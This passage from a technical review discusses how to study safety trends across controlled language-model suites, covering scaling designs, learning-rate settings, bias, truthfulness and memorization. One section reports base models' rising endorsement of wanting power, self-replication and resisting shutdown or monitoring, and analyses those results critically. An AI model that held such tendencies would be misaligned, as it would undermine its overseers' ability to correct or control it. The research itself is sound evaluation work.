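An equal-compute suite lets researchers see the whole U-shaped curve of loss against model size instead of inferring it from two families. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained enough sizes at each to see a clear minimum in the final loss. They fitted a parabola to the results at each budget and read off the best size. The minima show how the best size changes with compute, while each parabola shows the trade-off between a larger model and more text at a fixed budget.

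Held and colleagues built their 255 models in this way, on three corpora. They preferred the method because it requires fewer fitted constants at once than the five-constant formula, and so it is more stable. Their question was whether compute closes the gaps between different kinds of text. If the error on each kind falls as a power of compute F, then the ratio of two errors is also a power of F:

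G(F) = γF^Δβ.

Here γ sets the initial gap between the two kinds, and Δβ is the difference between their rates of improvement. When Δβ is positive, the disadvantaged kind improves more slowly and the gap widens.

Loss on written English from different countries was measured in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on vocabulary. With every tenfold increase in compute, performance on Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5% relative to English from the United States, depending on the corpus. Relative performance hardly changed for Singapore, and it worsened by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. These small shifts can change the ranking. On the openly licensed corpus, Singapore started behind Nigeria and overtook it at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Models improved faster on English from countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across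 ten national collections. By contrast, the gap between school subjects narrowed on the openly licensed corpus, where the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%.

A trend with compute can't show whether extra parameters or extra text changed the gaps between dialects. The separate tests of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) suggest that parameters were responsible, since the gaps changed as N grew but not as D grew. A fixed-token suite would therefore reveal the change, but checkpoints from a single model would not.

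The paper is inconsistent about the fixed token budget in its test of size alone. The budget is 10 billion in the text but about 500 million in a figure caption, which would make it a very different test. The tokens-only test used one 40M model, but the additive loss formula suggests its result might hold at other sizes. N and D don't interact in the formula, so if the formula held for each dialect separately, extra text would change the difference between two dialects' losses by the same amount at any size. A single 40M model can't test that assumption.

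### Why a checkpoint is not a finished model

Using intermediate checkpoints from one long run to vary D takes little extra compute, but they come before the learning rate has finished falling. Part of a run's improvement arrives only when the updates are small enough for the parameters to settle. Pythia's 1B model reaches 20 tokens per parameter at about step 9,500, 7% of the way through its run, when its learning rate is still near the peak. That checkpoint has processed a compute-optimal amount of text but has none of the improvement that comes from lowering the learning rate.

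Hoffmann and colleagues point out that when a model's learning rate is set to fall over 130 billion tokens, its loss at a much earlier point is higher than that of a model whose schedule ended there. Using these early losses therefore underestimates how well short training runs perform. Hoffmann and colleagues think this contributed to the advice in Kaplan's earlier study to spend a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. They trained each model size with four different schedule lengths, and at every compute level they examined, the run with the lowest loss was in the last 15% of its schedule.

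Comparing two Pythia sizes at the same step is still reasonable, because both are equally far through their schedules. Comparing an early and a late checkpoint of one model is riskier, because the later one has trained on more text and received smaller updates, and either could explain a difference in behavior.

The training schedule can also affect a safety measure. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a training text above an unused one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored about 0.68 on a 140M model that had finished a schedule of one pass through its data, but 0.573 on a model of the same size at the end of the first of ten planned passes.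 The researchers attribute the difference to the learning rates. If they are right, someone who used early checkpoints from a longer run to estimate the privacy risk of a short one would have underestimated it.

A warmup–stable–decay schedule solves much of the problem. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and drops at the end. The constant part doesn't depend on the run's planned length, so researchers can save a checkpoint during it and start a branch from there with its own short decay. Each branch produces a finished model, while the main run continues at the constant rate.

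A team that wants finished models at 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens, with the last 20% of each run used for decay, would process 300 billion tokens in four separate runs. With branches, the team needs one constant-rate run of 128 billion tokens and decays of 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion, for a total of 188 billion. But all four models then share their early training, so an unlucky start affects every point on the curve. Held and colleagues used this kind of schedule, with 5% warmup and 20% decay, but trained every model separately. They describe Gemstones, another 2025 suite, as built from branches.

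### Which safety question each design answers

Suppose that doubling N with D fixed changes some safety measure by s, and doubling D with N fixed changes it by t. If both changes are small and fairly steady, each design measures a different combination of s and t.

| Design | When N doubles | Change in the measure | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-token | D stays the same | s | Does a larger model pick up more of an unwanted behavior from the same text? |
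| Compute-optimal | D doubles | s + t | Will the behavior grow if developers scale up models and data together? |
| Equal-compute | D halves | s − t | For one training budget, is it safer to train a smaller model on more text or a larger one on less? |

The losses in the worked example fit this arithmetic well. Pythia gives s = −0.066. The two models of about 2.7 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.114, and one saw 5.7 times as much text as the other, which is two and a half doublings, so t = −0.046. The sum is −0.112, close to the −0.116 measured directly from Cerebras-GPT.

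For loss, s and t have the same sign, so the fixed-token and compute-optimal trends differ only in steepness. The equal-compute trend, s − t, can be positive or negative, which is why loss within one compute budget follows a U-shaped curve. When s and t have opposite signs, the fixed-token and compute-optimal trends can also differ in direction. For example, suppose leakage of private text rises by 3 points with each doubling of size and falls by 5 with each doubling of data. A fixed-token suite would correctly show leakage rising by 3 points per doubling of size, and a compute-optimal suite would correctly show it falling by 2.

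Hayes and colleagues saw a similar effect in their privacy experiments. Their attack uses many reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of texts, to measure how a text's loss differs between models that trained on it and models that didn't. They used 128 of these for each test. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes for one pass on the same 8.3 million texts, about 3.3 billion tokens, and the attack caught more training texts at any given false-alarm rate as the models grew. In another, they gave each model 20 tokens per parameter. The attack's score rose from 0.592 at 10M parameters to 0.699 at 85M, then was 0.689 at 302M, 0.547 at 489M, 0.654 at 604M and 0.553 at 1B. Between 85 million and 1 billion parameters, the risk increased with size when the data was fixed, but decreased unevenly when the data grew with the model.

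The fixed-data trend is better supported than the compute-optimal one, because the researchers repeated the fixed-data experiment 16 times with different seeds. They had expected the compute-optimal line to be flat, and the jump between 489M and 604M looks more like noise or uneven tuning than a real effect of size. But larger datasets could plausibly pull the line down. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, for a model of fixed size, a simpler version of the attack gets harder as the dataset grows. However, when Hayes and colleagues varied the dataset size for a 140M model, the attack worked best at around 1 million texts, with a score of 0.753, and less well with far fewer or far more. So t can change sign, and a result from one range of dataset sizes may not carry over to another.

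The choice of design also affects how to compare two models' exposure to a harmful text. In a fixed-token suite, a document that appears 100 times makes up the same share of every model's training data. In a compute-optimal suite, larger models train on more tokens, so 100 copies make up a smaller share of their data, and keeping the share constant requires more copies. A researcher who finds that larger models are more resistant to such a document therefore has to check whether they also saw more ordinary text, which would dilute it.

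## What still changes with size inside a suite

Two Pythia models of different sizes train on the same text in the same order, but they differ in more than their number of parameters because some settings have to change as a network grows. A suite often can't use the same value of a setting for every model and also have that value suit each model equally well.

### Shape and embeddings

Biderman and colleagues publish the shape and peak learning rate of every Pythia model. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, and heads are the parallel units in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. The embedding share covers the input lookup table and a separate output table of the same size, which converts the network's final state into a score for each vocabulary entry. The last column is width multiplied by learning rate, which is used later.

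| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Heads | Embedding share of parameters | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Width × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 73% | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 48% | 6.0 | 0.46 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 25% | 3.0 | 0.31 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 20% | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 15% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 9% | 1.6 | 0.41 |
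| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 6% | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.61 |

The models grow unevenly. From 410M to 1B, the width doubles, but the number of layers falls from 24 to 16 and the number of heads halves. The 1.4B model has the same width as the 1B, but eight more layers and twice as many heads. If a behavior appears between 1B and 1.4B, the extra depth could explain it just as well as the extra parameters.

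Shape probably matters little for the loss. Kaplan's study found that it had little effect at fixed size, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that Pythia's width-to-depth ratios are close to the optimum it predicts. Shape also doesn't explain every irregularity between neighboring sizes. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, Pythia 410M scores 56.7% and the 1B model scores 36.5%. But five of the eight models score exactly 36.5%, which suggests that they give the same answer to nearly every question.

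Embeddings affect parameter counts most in the smallest models. They make up 92% of the parameters in the 14M model, which was added later. From 14M to 70M, the total parameter count grows fivefold but the non-embedding count grows 16-fold, so the same scores show a much steeper trend when plotted against the total count.

### Learning rate and batch size

Training can become unstable if the learning rate is too high, or end before the model has improved enough if it is too low. The best rate usually falls as networks get wider, so Pythia uses lower rates for its wider models. *LpWM* (2026), a paper on models that learn to predict their environment, warns that when all widths share one rate, differences between them may come from how well each network trained.

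Tuning the learning rate separately for each size may not solve the problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that searching for the best rate at each size gave less stable fits than using a fixed rate. It suggests that a coarse search may miss each model's true optimum by a different amount. It recommends using a fixed rate or setting the rate with a fixed formula.

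Batch size involves a similar compromise. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, but the model makes fewer updates on the same amount of text. Pythia uses one batch size for all its models, while Cerebras-GPT mostly increases it with model size. Dey and colleagues also increased the 13B Cerebras-GPT model's batch from 720 to 1,080 sequences after 84 billion tokens, a third of the way through training, because its validation loss was drifting away from its training loss. The smaller models had no comparable change.

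The same suite has a less visible difference in the share of training spent on warmup, the initial rise in the learning rate. Every standard Cerebras-GPT model warms up over 375 million tokens, which is 17% of the 111M model's training but about 0.15% of the 13B model's. The decay shape also changes between the two largest models, from linear at 6.7B to cosine at 13B, although Dey and colleagues found that linear decay tended to work better.

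### How μP makes one learning rate fit many widths

Cerebras trained its second set of models with maximal update parameterization, or μP. To see how it works, take one unit in a hidden layer of width d. It computes a weighted sum of d inputs, each of typical size 1:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

1. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. If each weight has a variance of 1/d, h has a typical size of about 1 at any width.
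2. Adam, the optimizer behind both Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. These moves are coordinated, because each one pushes h in the direction that lowers the loss. The changes therefore add up instead of cancelling, and h moves by about η × d.
3. Doubling the width at the same η doubles the change in h. A rate that suited the narrow network is now too high.
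4. μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by d. One step then changes h by about the same amount at every width, so the best base rate for a small network stays close to the best for a large one.

The output layer also sums over d values, and μP initializes its weights with a smaller variance, proportional to 1/d². The input embedding only looks up a row, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves the result for linear networks, but the evidence for transformers is mostly experimental.

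This reasoning makes Pythia's falling learning rate look less like a failure to control a variable. From 70M to 12B, width grows tenfold and the learning rate falls by a factor of 8.3, so their product, shown in the table's last column, stays within a factor of two. The product changes most between 410M and 1B, where width doubles but the rate stays the same. Unlike μP, Pythia also lowers the embedding layer's learning rate as width grows. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that this layer's rate strongly affects how well hyperparameters transfer.

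Dey and colleagues tuned a 40M μP model and reused its base rate of 0.006 for five larger ones. These are the losses on the Pile's test set:

| Size | Standard | μP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 2.608 | 2.588 | −0.8% |
| 256M | 2.349 | 2.359 | +0.4% |
| 590M | 2.181 | 2.155 | −1.2% |
| 1.3B | 1.997 | 1.984 | −0.7% |
| 2.7B | 1.834 | 1.846 | +0.7% |

The reported improvement in loss is 0.43%, measured against the scaling law fitted to the standard models. Averaging the pairs directly gives about 0.3%, which is roughly the variation expected between repeated runs of one model, so the improvement is not very convincing.

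The gain in regularity is larger. The standard models scatter around the law with a standard deviation of 0.66%, and the μP models with only 0.04%. Five models with ordinary run-to-run variation of 0.35% would almost never fit that closely, so I suspect some luck there too. Still, irregular settings can distort a trend. From 590M to 2.7B, the standard models' loss falls by 0.347, against 0.309 under μP, so size appears to help 12% more even though the data, sizes and token counts are the same. Dey and colleagues think they were lucky with the settings of the standard 2.7B model.

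μP has limits as a control. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the original method of carrying settings over covered only width, with depth added later, and that its benefit appears mainly early in training unless weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) is adjusted too. In the experiments of *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), the best rate still drifted slightly upward with width. And *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that μP steadied the best rate without lowering the loss or making models less sensitive to a wrong one. That sensitivity grew with size, and faster with depth than with width.

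### How poor settings distort a scaling curve

The disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies is the best evidence that such details matter. In the relation N_opt ∝ C^a, Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 and Chinchilla's was about 0.5. To find out why they differed, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analyzed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

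They first imitated Kaplan's setup on the RefinedWeb web corpus and got an exponent of 0.84, then corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan's compute estimate had left out the output layer, an omission of about 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. Including that layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's warmup was also too long for small models, some of which reached the best token count for their compute budget before warmup ended. Setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters lowered the exponent to 0.60.

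Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the explanation the Chinchilla team had favored, only brought the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one of Adam's averaging constants separately for each model size closed the rest of the gap, even with no decay, and the final exponent was 0.50. With ten times the compute, the recommended model would be 6.8 times larger under the first setup and 3.1 times larger under the last. Repeating the experiment on a second corpus gave nearly the same sequence of exponents.

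Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the batch size and learning rate lowered the loss a lot at small scales and very little at large ones. Using large-model settings for every model in a suite therefore makes the small ones worse and exaggerates the benefit of size. Pythia may be partly affected. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, the 70M model's training loss bottoms out around step 50,000 and then rises, so its final checkpoint is not its best. The cause is unclear, and could be the very long training as much as the settings.

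*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by deliberately varying model shape. Its suite has over 4,000 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters, with many combinations of width and depth and extra runs that change the learning rate and its final decay. The recommendations from a fitted scaling law were highly sensitive to the experimental design and to which checkpoints were included in the fit. These studies measured loss. Nobody has shown how much the same mistakes would distort a curve for bias or memorization, but they could affect any measure that depends on how well a model has learned its data.

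### Faults in released suites

The current Pythia models are the second version. In the first, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained on batches of 4 million tokens and the others on 2 million. The learning rate of the 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero, while that of the smaller models stopped at 10% of its peak. Any jump between 2.8B and 6.9B could therefore have come from the extra decay rather than from model size. Biderman and colleagues retrained every model with uniform settings and replaced the public files on March 31, 2023. They also reran their analyses, although they had not expected the changes to affect their findings much. The two rounds together took 544,280 hours on A100 chips.

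The retraining also used a faster implementation of attention, which appeared to change the range of some models' outputs. A user who compared the two versions in the Hugging Face post *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0* found that the average raw score had risen from 0.016 to 0.091. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this matters mainly to people who analyze the raw scores. The models were also renamed in January 2023, when their parameter counts began to include embeddings. The model called "Pythia 13B" in early papers is now called 12B, and "19M" is now called 70M.

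Some faults remained after the retraining. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* traces the defect in the 1B model to the checkpoint at step 116,000, which appears to come from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other, but those at step 116,000 don't fit between them. The 1B model also trained in a different number format from the 1.4B. The 1B model's public loss log joins three runs and lacks the first 2,000 steps, though the runs agree almost perfectly where they overlap. The 410M log joins two runs at step 35,000, where the overlapping losses differ by up to 0.019. A spliced log doesn't mean the released weights are wrong, but a small bump in the loss near the join is weak evidence of a change in the model.

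The BLOOM models differ slightly in their training data. When training of a model became unstable, its developers rewound the run and skipped the text that had triggered the instability. Biderman and colleagues say the resulting differences are undocumented.

### Checks before crediting a trend to size

- Put each model's settings next to its score. In Pythia, the learning rate is the same at 6.9B and 12B, and the number of layers and heads is the same at 2.8B and 6.9B. An effect that appears across both steps is harder to blame on any one of these settings.
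- Plot the trend against total and non-embedding parameters, then refit it without the models below 410M. A trend that depends on the smallest models may reflect poor training or the embedding share.
- Leave out Pythia 1B, which is unusual in shape, relative learning rate and number format. For studies of training over time, leave out its step 116,000 in any case.
- Repeat the measurement on the first version of Pythia, which is still available. If a result changes between versions, batch size or decay may be responsible.
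- Compare the effect with the variation between random seeds, and look for it in a second suite with different settings, such as the μP models from Cerebras.

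## Bias, truthfulness and risk statements measured across base models

The least compute-intensive safety study on a controlled suite needs no further training. Researchers ask base models of several sizes the same questions and plot the answers against size or compute. Held and colleagues did this with their 255 models to see whether more compute makes a base model more likely to endorse worrying statements, such as that it wants power or objects to being shut down.

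### Statements about AI risk

The questions come from 154 sets that Anthropic generated with language models, each set covering one narrow tendency. Held and colleagues sorted 28 of these sets into five clusters, since pooling the questions makes the trends less noisy. For each cluster, they averaged the probability that a model gave to the risky answers. They tracked this average across the compute-optimal models, so parameters and training text both increase along the trend. The table gives the slopes in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, except for the three rising clusters, where it gives only the direction.

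| Cluster | Question sets | Typical tendencies | CommonPile | DCLM | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 6 | Wanting more intelligence or more training compute | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Influence | 8 | Wanting popularity, wealth or power | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Self-replication | 3 | Wanting to copy itself or build AIs with the same goals | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Scheming | 6 | Accepting deception, acquiring power discreetly | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
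| Incorrigibility | 5 | Objecting to shutdown, new goals or human monitoring | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that scale by default increases the risks tied to capability and influence, but that adversarial tendencies would need additional pressure to emerge.

The slopes for the adversarial clusters are tiny. The probability of an incorrigible answer falls by 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, or less than 0.8 points over the study's whole range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. If that trend continued for six more tenfold increases, which the data don't guarantee, the probability would fall by another 2.3 points. Incorrigibility falls on all three corpora, but more than ten times faster on Nemotron-CC than on CommonPile. Scheming shows no consistent trend. Each setting was run only once, so the variation between random seeds is unknown, and a change of a few hundredths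 of a point could easily be noise.

Held and colleagues also compared the clusters using the relative scaling law from their dialect study, G(F) = γF^Δβ. G is the loss on one cluster's risky answers divided by the loss on the self-improvement answers, and F is compute. A higher loss means a lower probability, so a positive Δβ means the cluster becomes less likely relative to self-improvement as compute grows.

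For example, suppose a model starts at 50% on both clusters, and only incorrigibility changes, at the Nemotron-CC rate. Ten times the compute lowers incorrigibility to 49.61%. The loss on that answer, −ln p, rises from 0.693 to 0.701, so G grows by about 1.1%, and Δβ is log₁₀(1.011), about 0.005.

On all three corpora, scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to self-improvement, while influence and self-replication stayed close to it. On CommonPile, scheming answers fell in relative terms only because self-improvement answers became more likely, not because scheming answers became less likely.

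### What a "yes" from a base model means

When asked whether it wants to be more intelligent, a base model predicts which answer would come next in a document of that kind, so its "yes" is a poor guide to what it would do. Many people would like to be smarter, richer or more popular, but far fewer would admit to deceiving others. A model that gets better at predicting human answers could therefore produce much the same split between clusters without having any goals of its own.

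The clusters are also debatable. Wanting power is classed as influence, while wanting to acquire it discreetly is classed as scheming. The self-improvement cluster includes wanting to grow more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators, which seems as adversarial as anything under incorrigibility. Moving a few sets to other clusters might change the contrast between capability and adversarial risks.

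Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints, including all the Pythia sizes from 14M to 12B. Three properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. During training, models came to rely less on word frequency and more on longer sequences, and larger models moved further in that direction.

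Michaelov and colleagues' result may not carry over directly, because they used ordinary words in web sentences, not answers to questions about power. But the changes are only a few tenths of a point, small enough that they could come from a shift in how readily a model says "yes" to anything. Asking the same models about harmless statements in the same format would be a useful control. If agreement with those also rose, much of the apparent increase in risk would disappear.

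The format of a question can change a scaling trend even when the content stays the same. Held and colleagues tested this on the MMLU knowledge questions. When a model had to choose a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss. Showing no options and scoring the full text of each answer raised this to 68%, but lowered the best accuracy from 82.0% to 57.7%. As a compromise, they showed the options and scored the letter together with the answer text. Scale then explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81.3%. Questions with only "yes" and "no" as answers avoid some of these difficulties, though the wording can still matter.

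### Social bias

Dey and colleagues measured social bias in both Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50 means no overall preference. These are the Pythia scores for the average and four of the nine categories:

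| Pythia model | Average | Gender | Race | Nationality | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 56.6 | 58.1 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| 160M | 55.8 | 55.9 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 66.2 |
| 410M | 60.1 | 61.9 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| 1B | 61.1 | 62.2 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.4B | 61.8 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 57.4 | 72.3 |
| 2.8B | 62.9 | 63.1 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 78.5 |
| 6.9B | 65.6 | 66.6 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
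| 12B | 64.0 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 72.3 |

The average rises by 7.4 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. That slope is nearly nine times the steepest one for incorrigibility, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ. The rise is uneven, since the 12B model scores lower than the 6.9B and the disability score is the same at 410M as at 12B.

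Dey and colleagues suggest that models trained on a fixed amount of text may pick up similar levels of bias whatever their size. That fits the disability scores for models above 410M parameters, but not the averages.

Comparing the two suites helps separate the effects of model size and amount of training text. Cerebras-GPT 1.3B has an average bias score of 57.6, against 61.8 for Pythia 1.4B, which is almost the same size but trained on 11 times as much text. Training on more text therefore seems to increase bias. At roughly equal compute, however, the Cerebras-GPT models score 1 to 2 points higher than their Pythia counterparts. Both results make sense if bias increases as a model gets better at predicting the Pile, since stereotypes are among the patterns in that text. But the differences in score are modest, and the suites also differ in other ways.

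For comparison, Dey and colleagues list CrowS-Pairs scores for three much larger models: LLaMA 65B at 66.6, GPT-3 at 67.2 and Meta's OPT 175B at 69.5. OPT scores above GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories. These models come from different developers, so their ranking can't be attributed to scale. Dey and colleagues did not test Cerebras-GPT for toxicity, which CrowS-Pairs doesn't measure, because a model can prefer stereotyped sentences without often producing abusive text.

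Biderman and colleagues measured gender bias in Pythia with CrowS-Pairs and with WinoBias, which tests which pronoun a model matches to a person in a given occupation. The larger models were more biased on CrowS-Pairs. On WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotypical bias, perhaps because these models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

Neither test was designed for models that generate text, so Biderman and colleagues had to adapt both. They used a revised English version of CrowS-Pairs because critics had questioned the validity of the original. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and it is unclear whether the bias changed or the test is unreliable. It is therefore safer to name the test when claiming that bias grows with scale.

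### Is loss a better guide than size?

If bias depends on how well a model has learned its text, loss might predict behavior better than parameter count does. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using OPT checkpoints at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were trained on the same data, which included 180 billion unique tokens, but with different batch sizes and numbers of steps. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as loss falls.

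The researchers tracked individual words in held-out text and fitted a line to each word's perplexity over the rest of training, to classify the word as still being learned, already learned or getting worse. Only around 60% of the words fit one of these categories. Words that a 1.3B model had learned after a tenth of its training had also been learned by the larger models, but the smaller models were still improving on many of the words that the 175B model had learned. When the researchers plotted predictions against overall perplexity instead of compute, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped.

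The same held for 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. Xia and colleagues gave each model a few worked examples before every question and found that perplexity strongly predicted performance regardless of model size. A large model partway through training thus performed much like a smaller one that reached the same perplexity later.

The bias scores allow a small check of this idea. Cerebras-GPT 1.3B has a test loss of 1.997, and the closest Pythia model by loss is the 410M, at 1.971. Their average bias scores differ by 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 points between Cerebras-GPT 1.3B and Pythia 1.4B, its closest match by size. Matching by loss therefore gives somewhat closer bias scores than matching by size here, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

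Overall loss may not fully determine how a model treats different dialects. Held and colleagues found that adding parameters changed the dialect gaps they measured, but adding training text did not. Two models that reached the same loss, one through more parameters and the other through more text, could therefore treat Nigerian English differently.

Comparing checkpoints at equal perplexity also has the problem of unfinished schedules, because the larger model is usually at an earlier point in its schedule. This could hide real differences between sizes or create spurious ones.

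Loss on a specific task may be a more reliable guide than loss on general text. Held and colleagues used their own suite and an additional 8B model to fit a curve that predicts a model's MMLU accuracy from its loss on the answers. The curve also predicted accuracy reliably for models not used in the fit, including OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. These families have very different training recipes, so this is fairly strong evidence, but only for tests of knowledge.

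Results from the newer OLMo models also support the idea that training follows a regular course. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Pythia models learned skills in a similar order, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. They also found that models usually learned tasks combining two skills after learning the separate skills. For instance, models usually learned to turn "run" into "running" before they could turn it into "RUNNING".

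Grammar and arithmetic are simple skills with one correct answer. Whether a model endorses deception or favors a stereotype depends on the content of its training text, which can differ even between corpora that teach the same skills.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, gave the best-known example of a safety measure getting worse with size. Among the GPT-Neo models and the related GPT-J, the larger ones gave fewer truthful answers. The usual explanation is that larger models imitate human text better, including its mistakes. The models in this early family had slightly different training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. The questions were also chosen for their tempting wrong answers, and truthfulness on other questions can improve with size.

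In the OPT study, Xia and colleagues looked for text to which small models assign a higher probability than large ones do. They expected the incorrect answers in 74 BIG-Bench tasks to qualify, but larger models assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy improved during training because the gap between the two probabilities widened. A rising probability for a false statement therefore does not by itself show that a model is becoming less truthful. It would have to rise relative to the probability of the true answer, which may well happen where the misconception is more common in the training text than the correction.

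Replacing words with random ones failed too. Even when every word was random, the larger models predicted the sequence better, probably because they are better at picking up patterns from whatever text they are given. So the researchers generated suitable text by setting two models against each other. At each position they computed

p′ = p_small − p_large,

where p_small is the 125M model's probability for a token and p_large is the 30B model's. They discarded tokens with negative scores, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and chose the next token from those.

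The resulting text, which the researchers call hallucinated, was grammatical but made little sense, with sentences such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Its perplexity rose steadily with model size, including for the 1.3B, 6.7B and 13B models, which were not used to generate it. The GPT-Neo models followed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to OPT.

The checkpoints show that early in training, all the models assign increasing probability to this kind of text. The 125M model stays at that stage, while the larger models later assign the text lower probabilities. Some of this trend is built in, because the method selects text to which a 30B model assigns low probability. The trend alone therefore doesn't show that scale cures hallucination. The method also can't detect false statements to which both models assign high probability, the kind that TruthfulQA is designed to test.

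In the word-level results, some words became harder for the 1.3B model to predict as training went on. In larger models, the same words became harder and then easier again. A behavior that worsens up to a few billion parameters may therefore improve beyond that, so the downward trend in the GPT-Neo family could have reversed at larger sizes.

### How often a fact appears

A model can also give a false answer because the fact was rare in its training data. Earlier studies had found that models answer more accurately about things that appear often in their training data, but few of those models had enough checkpoints to show when this link develops. Biderman and colleagues looked for the link in the deduplicated Pythia models, whose known data order let them count the relevant occurrences each checkpoint had been trained on.

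The researchers tested the models on trivia questions and simple arithmetic. For each trivia question, they counted the training sequences that contained all the important names in the question and its answer. They then grouped questions with similar counts and calculated the accuracy of each group. The models saw four example questions before answering the trivia questions. In the arithmetic task, the models had to add or multiply two numbers, the first between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. The researchers compared a model's accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the training data.

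In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to rise with frequency after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. The link was absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth kept widening as training continued. Every model had processed the same 136 billion tokens by step 65,000, so less exposure to the facts cannot explain why the link was largely absent from the smaller models.

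Biderman and colleagues call the link between number frequency and accuracy an emergent property of larger models, but a floor effect could explain much of this pattern. Models below 1 billion parameters rarely answered the arithmetic questions correctly, even after 16 examples. If accuracy is close to zero for both common and rare numbers, it can't vary much with frequency. A more sensitive measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, might show the link growing gradually from a smaller model size. The threshold of 2.8 billion parameters may also be imprecise, because there is no Pythia model between 1.4 and 2.8 billion.

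The study also does not prove that repetition causes the accuracy. Well-known facts appear more often, but they may also appear in clearer contexts or make for easier questions. Still, the larger models were less accurate on obscure subjects than on familiar ones, which is a reason not to judge a model's truthfulness by an average over mostly familiar facts.

This result also affects how to interpret the flat scheming scores in Held and colleagues' risk study. By step 65,000, Pythia 2.8B had used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, twenty times as many as the largest training run in that study. If willingness to scheme took as much compute to appear as this link between frequency and accuracy, the scores would have been flat across all the models they tested.

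## Memorization of training data across released models

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Researchers have studied it more than any other safety trend on these suites. A model that memorizes can expose private details, such as phone numbers, or reproduce copyrighted work. Open suites let anyone measure memorization by comparing a model's output with its training data.

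### When a text counts as memorized

The usual measure is extractable memorization. A researcher prompts the model with k tokens from a training text and has it generate the next ℓ tokens by choosing the most probable token each time. The text counts as memorized if all ℓ tokens match the original. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues used k = ℓ = 32, which they call a largely arbitrary choice, and tested the first 64 tokens of every 2,048-token training sequence.

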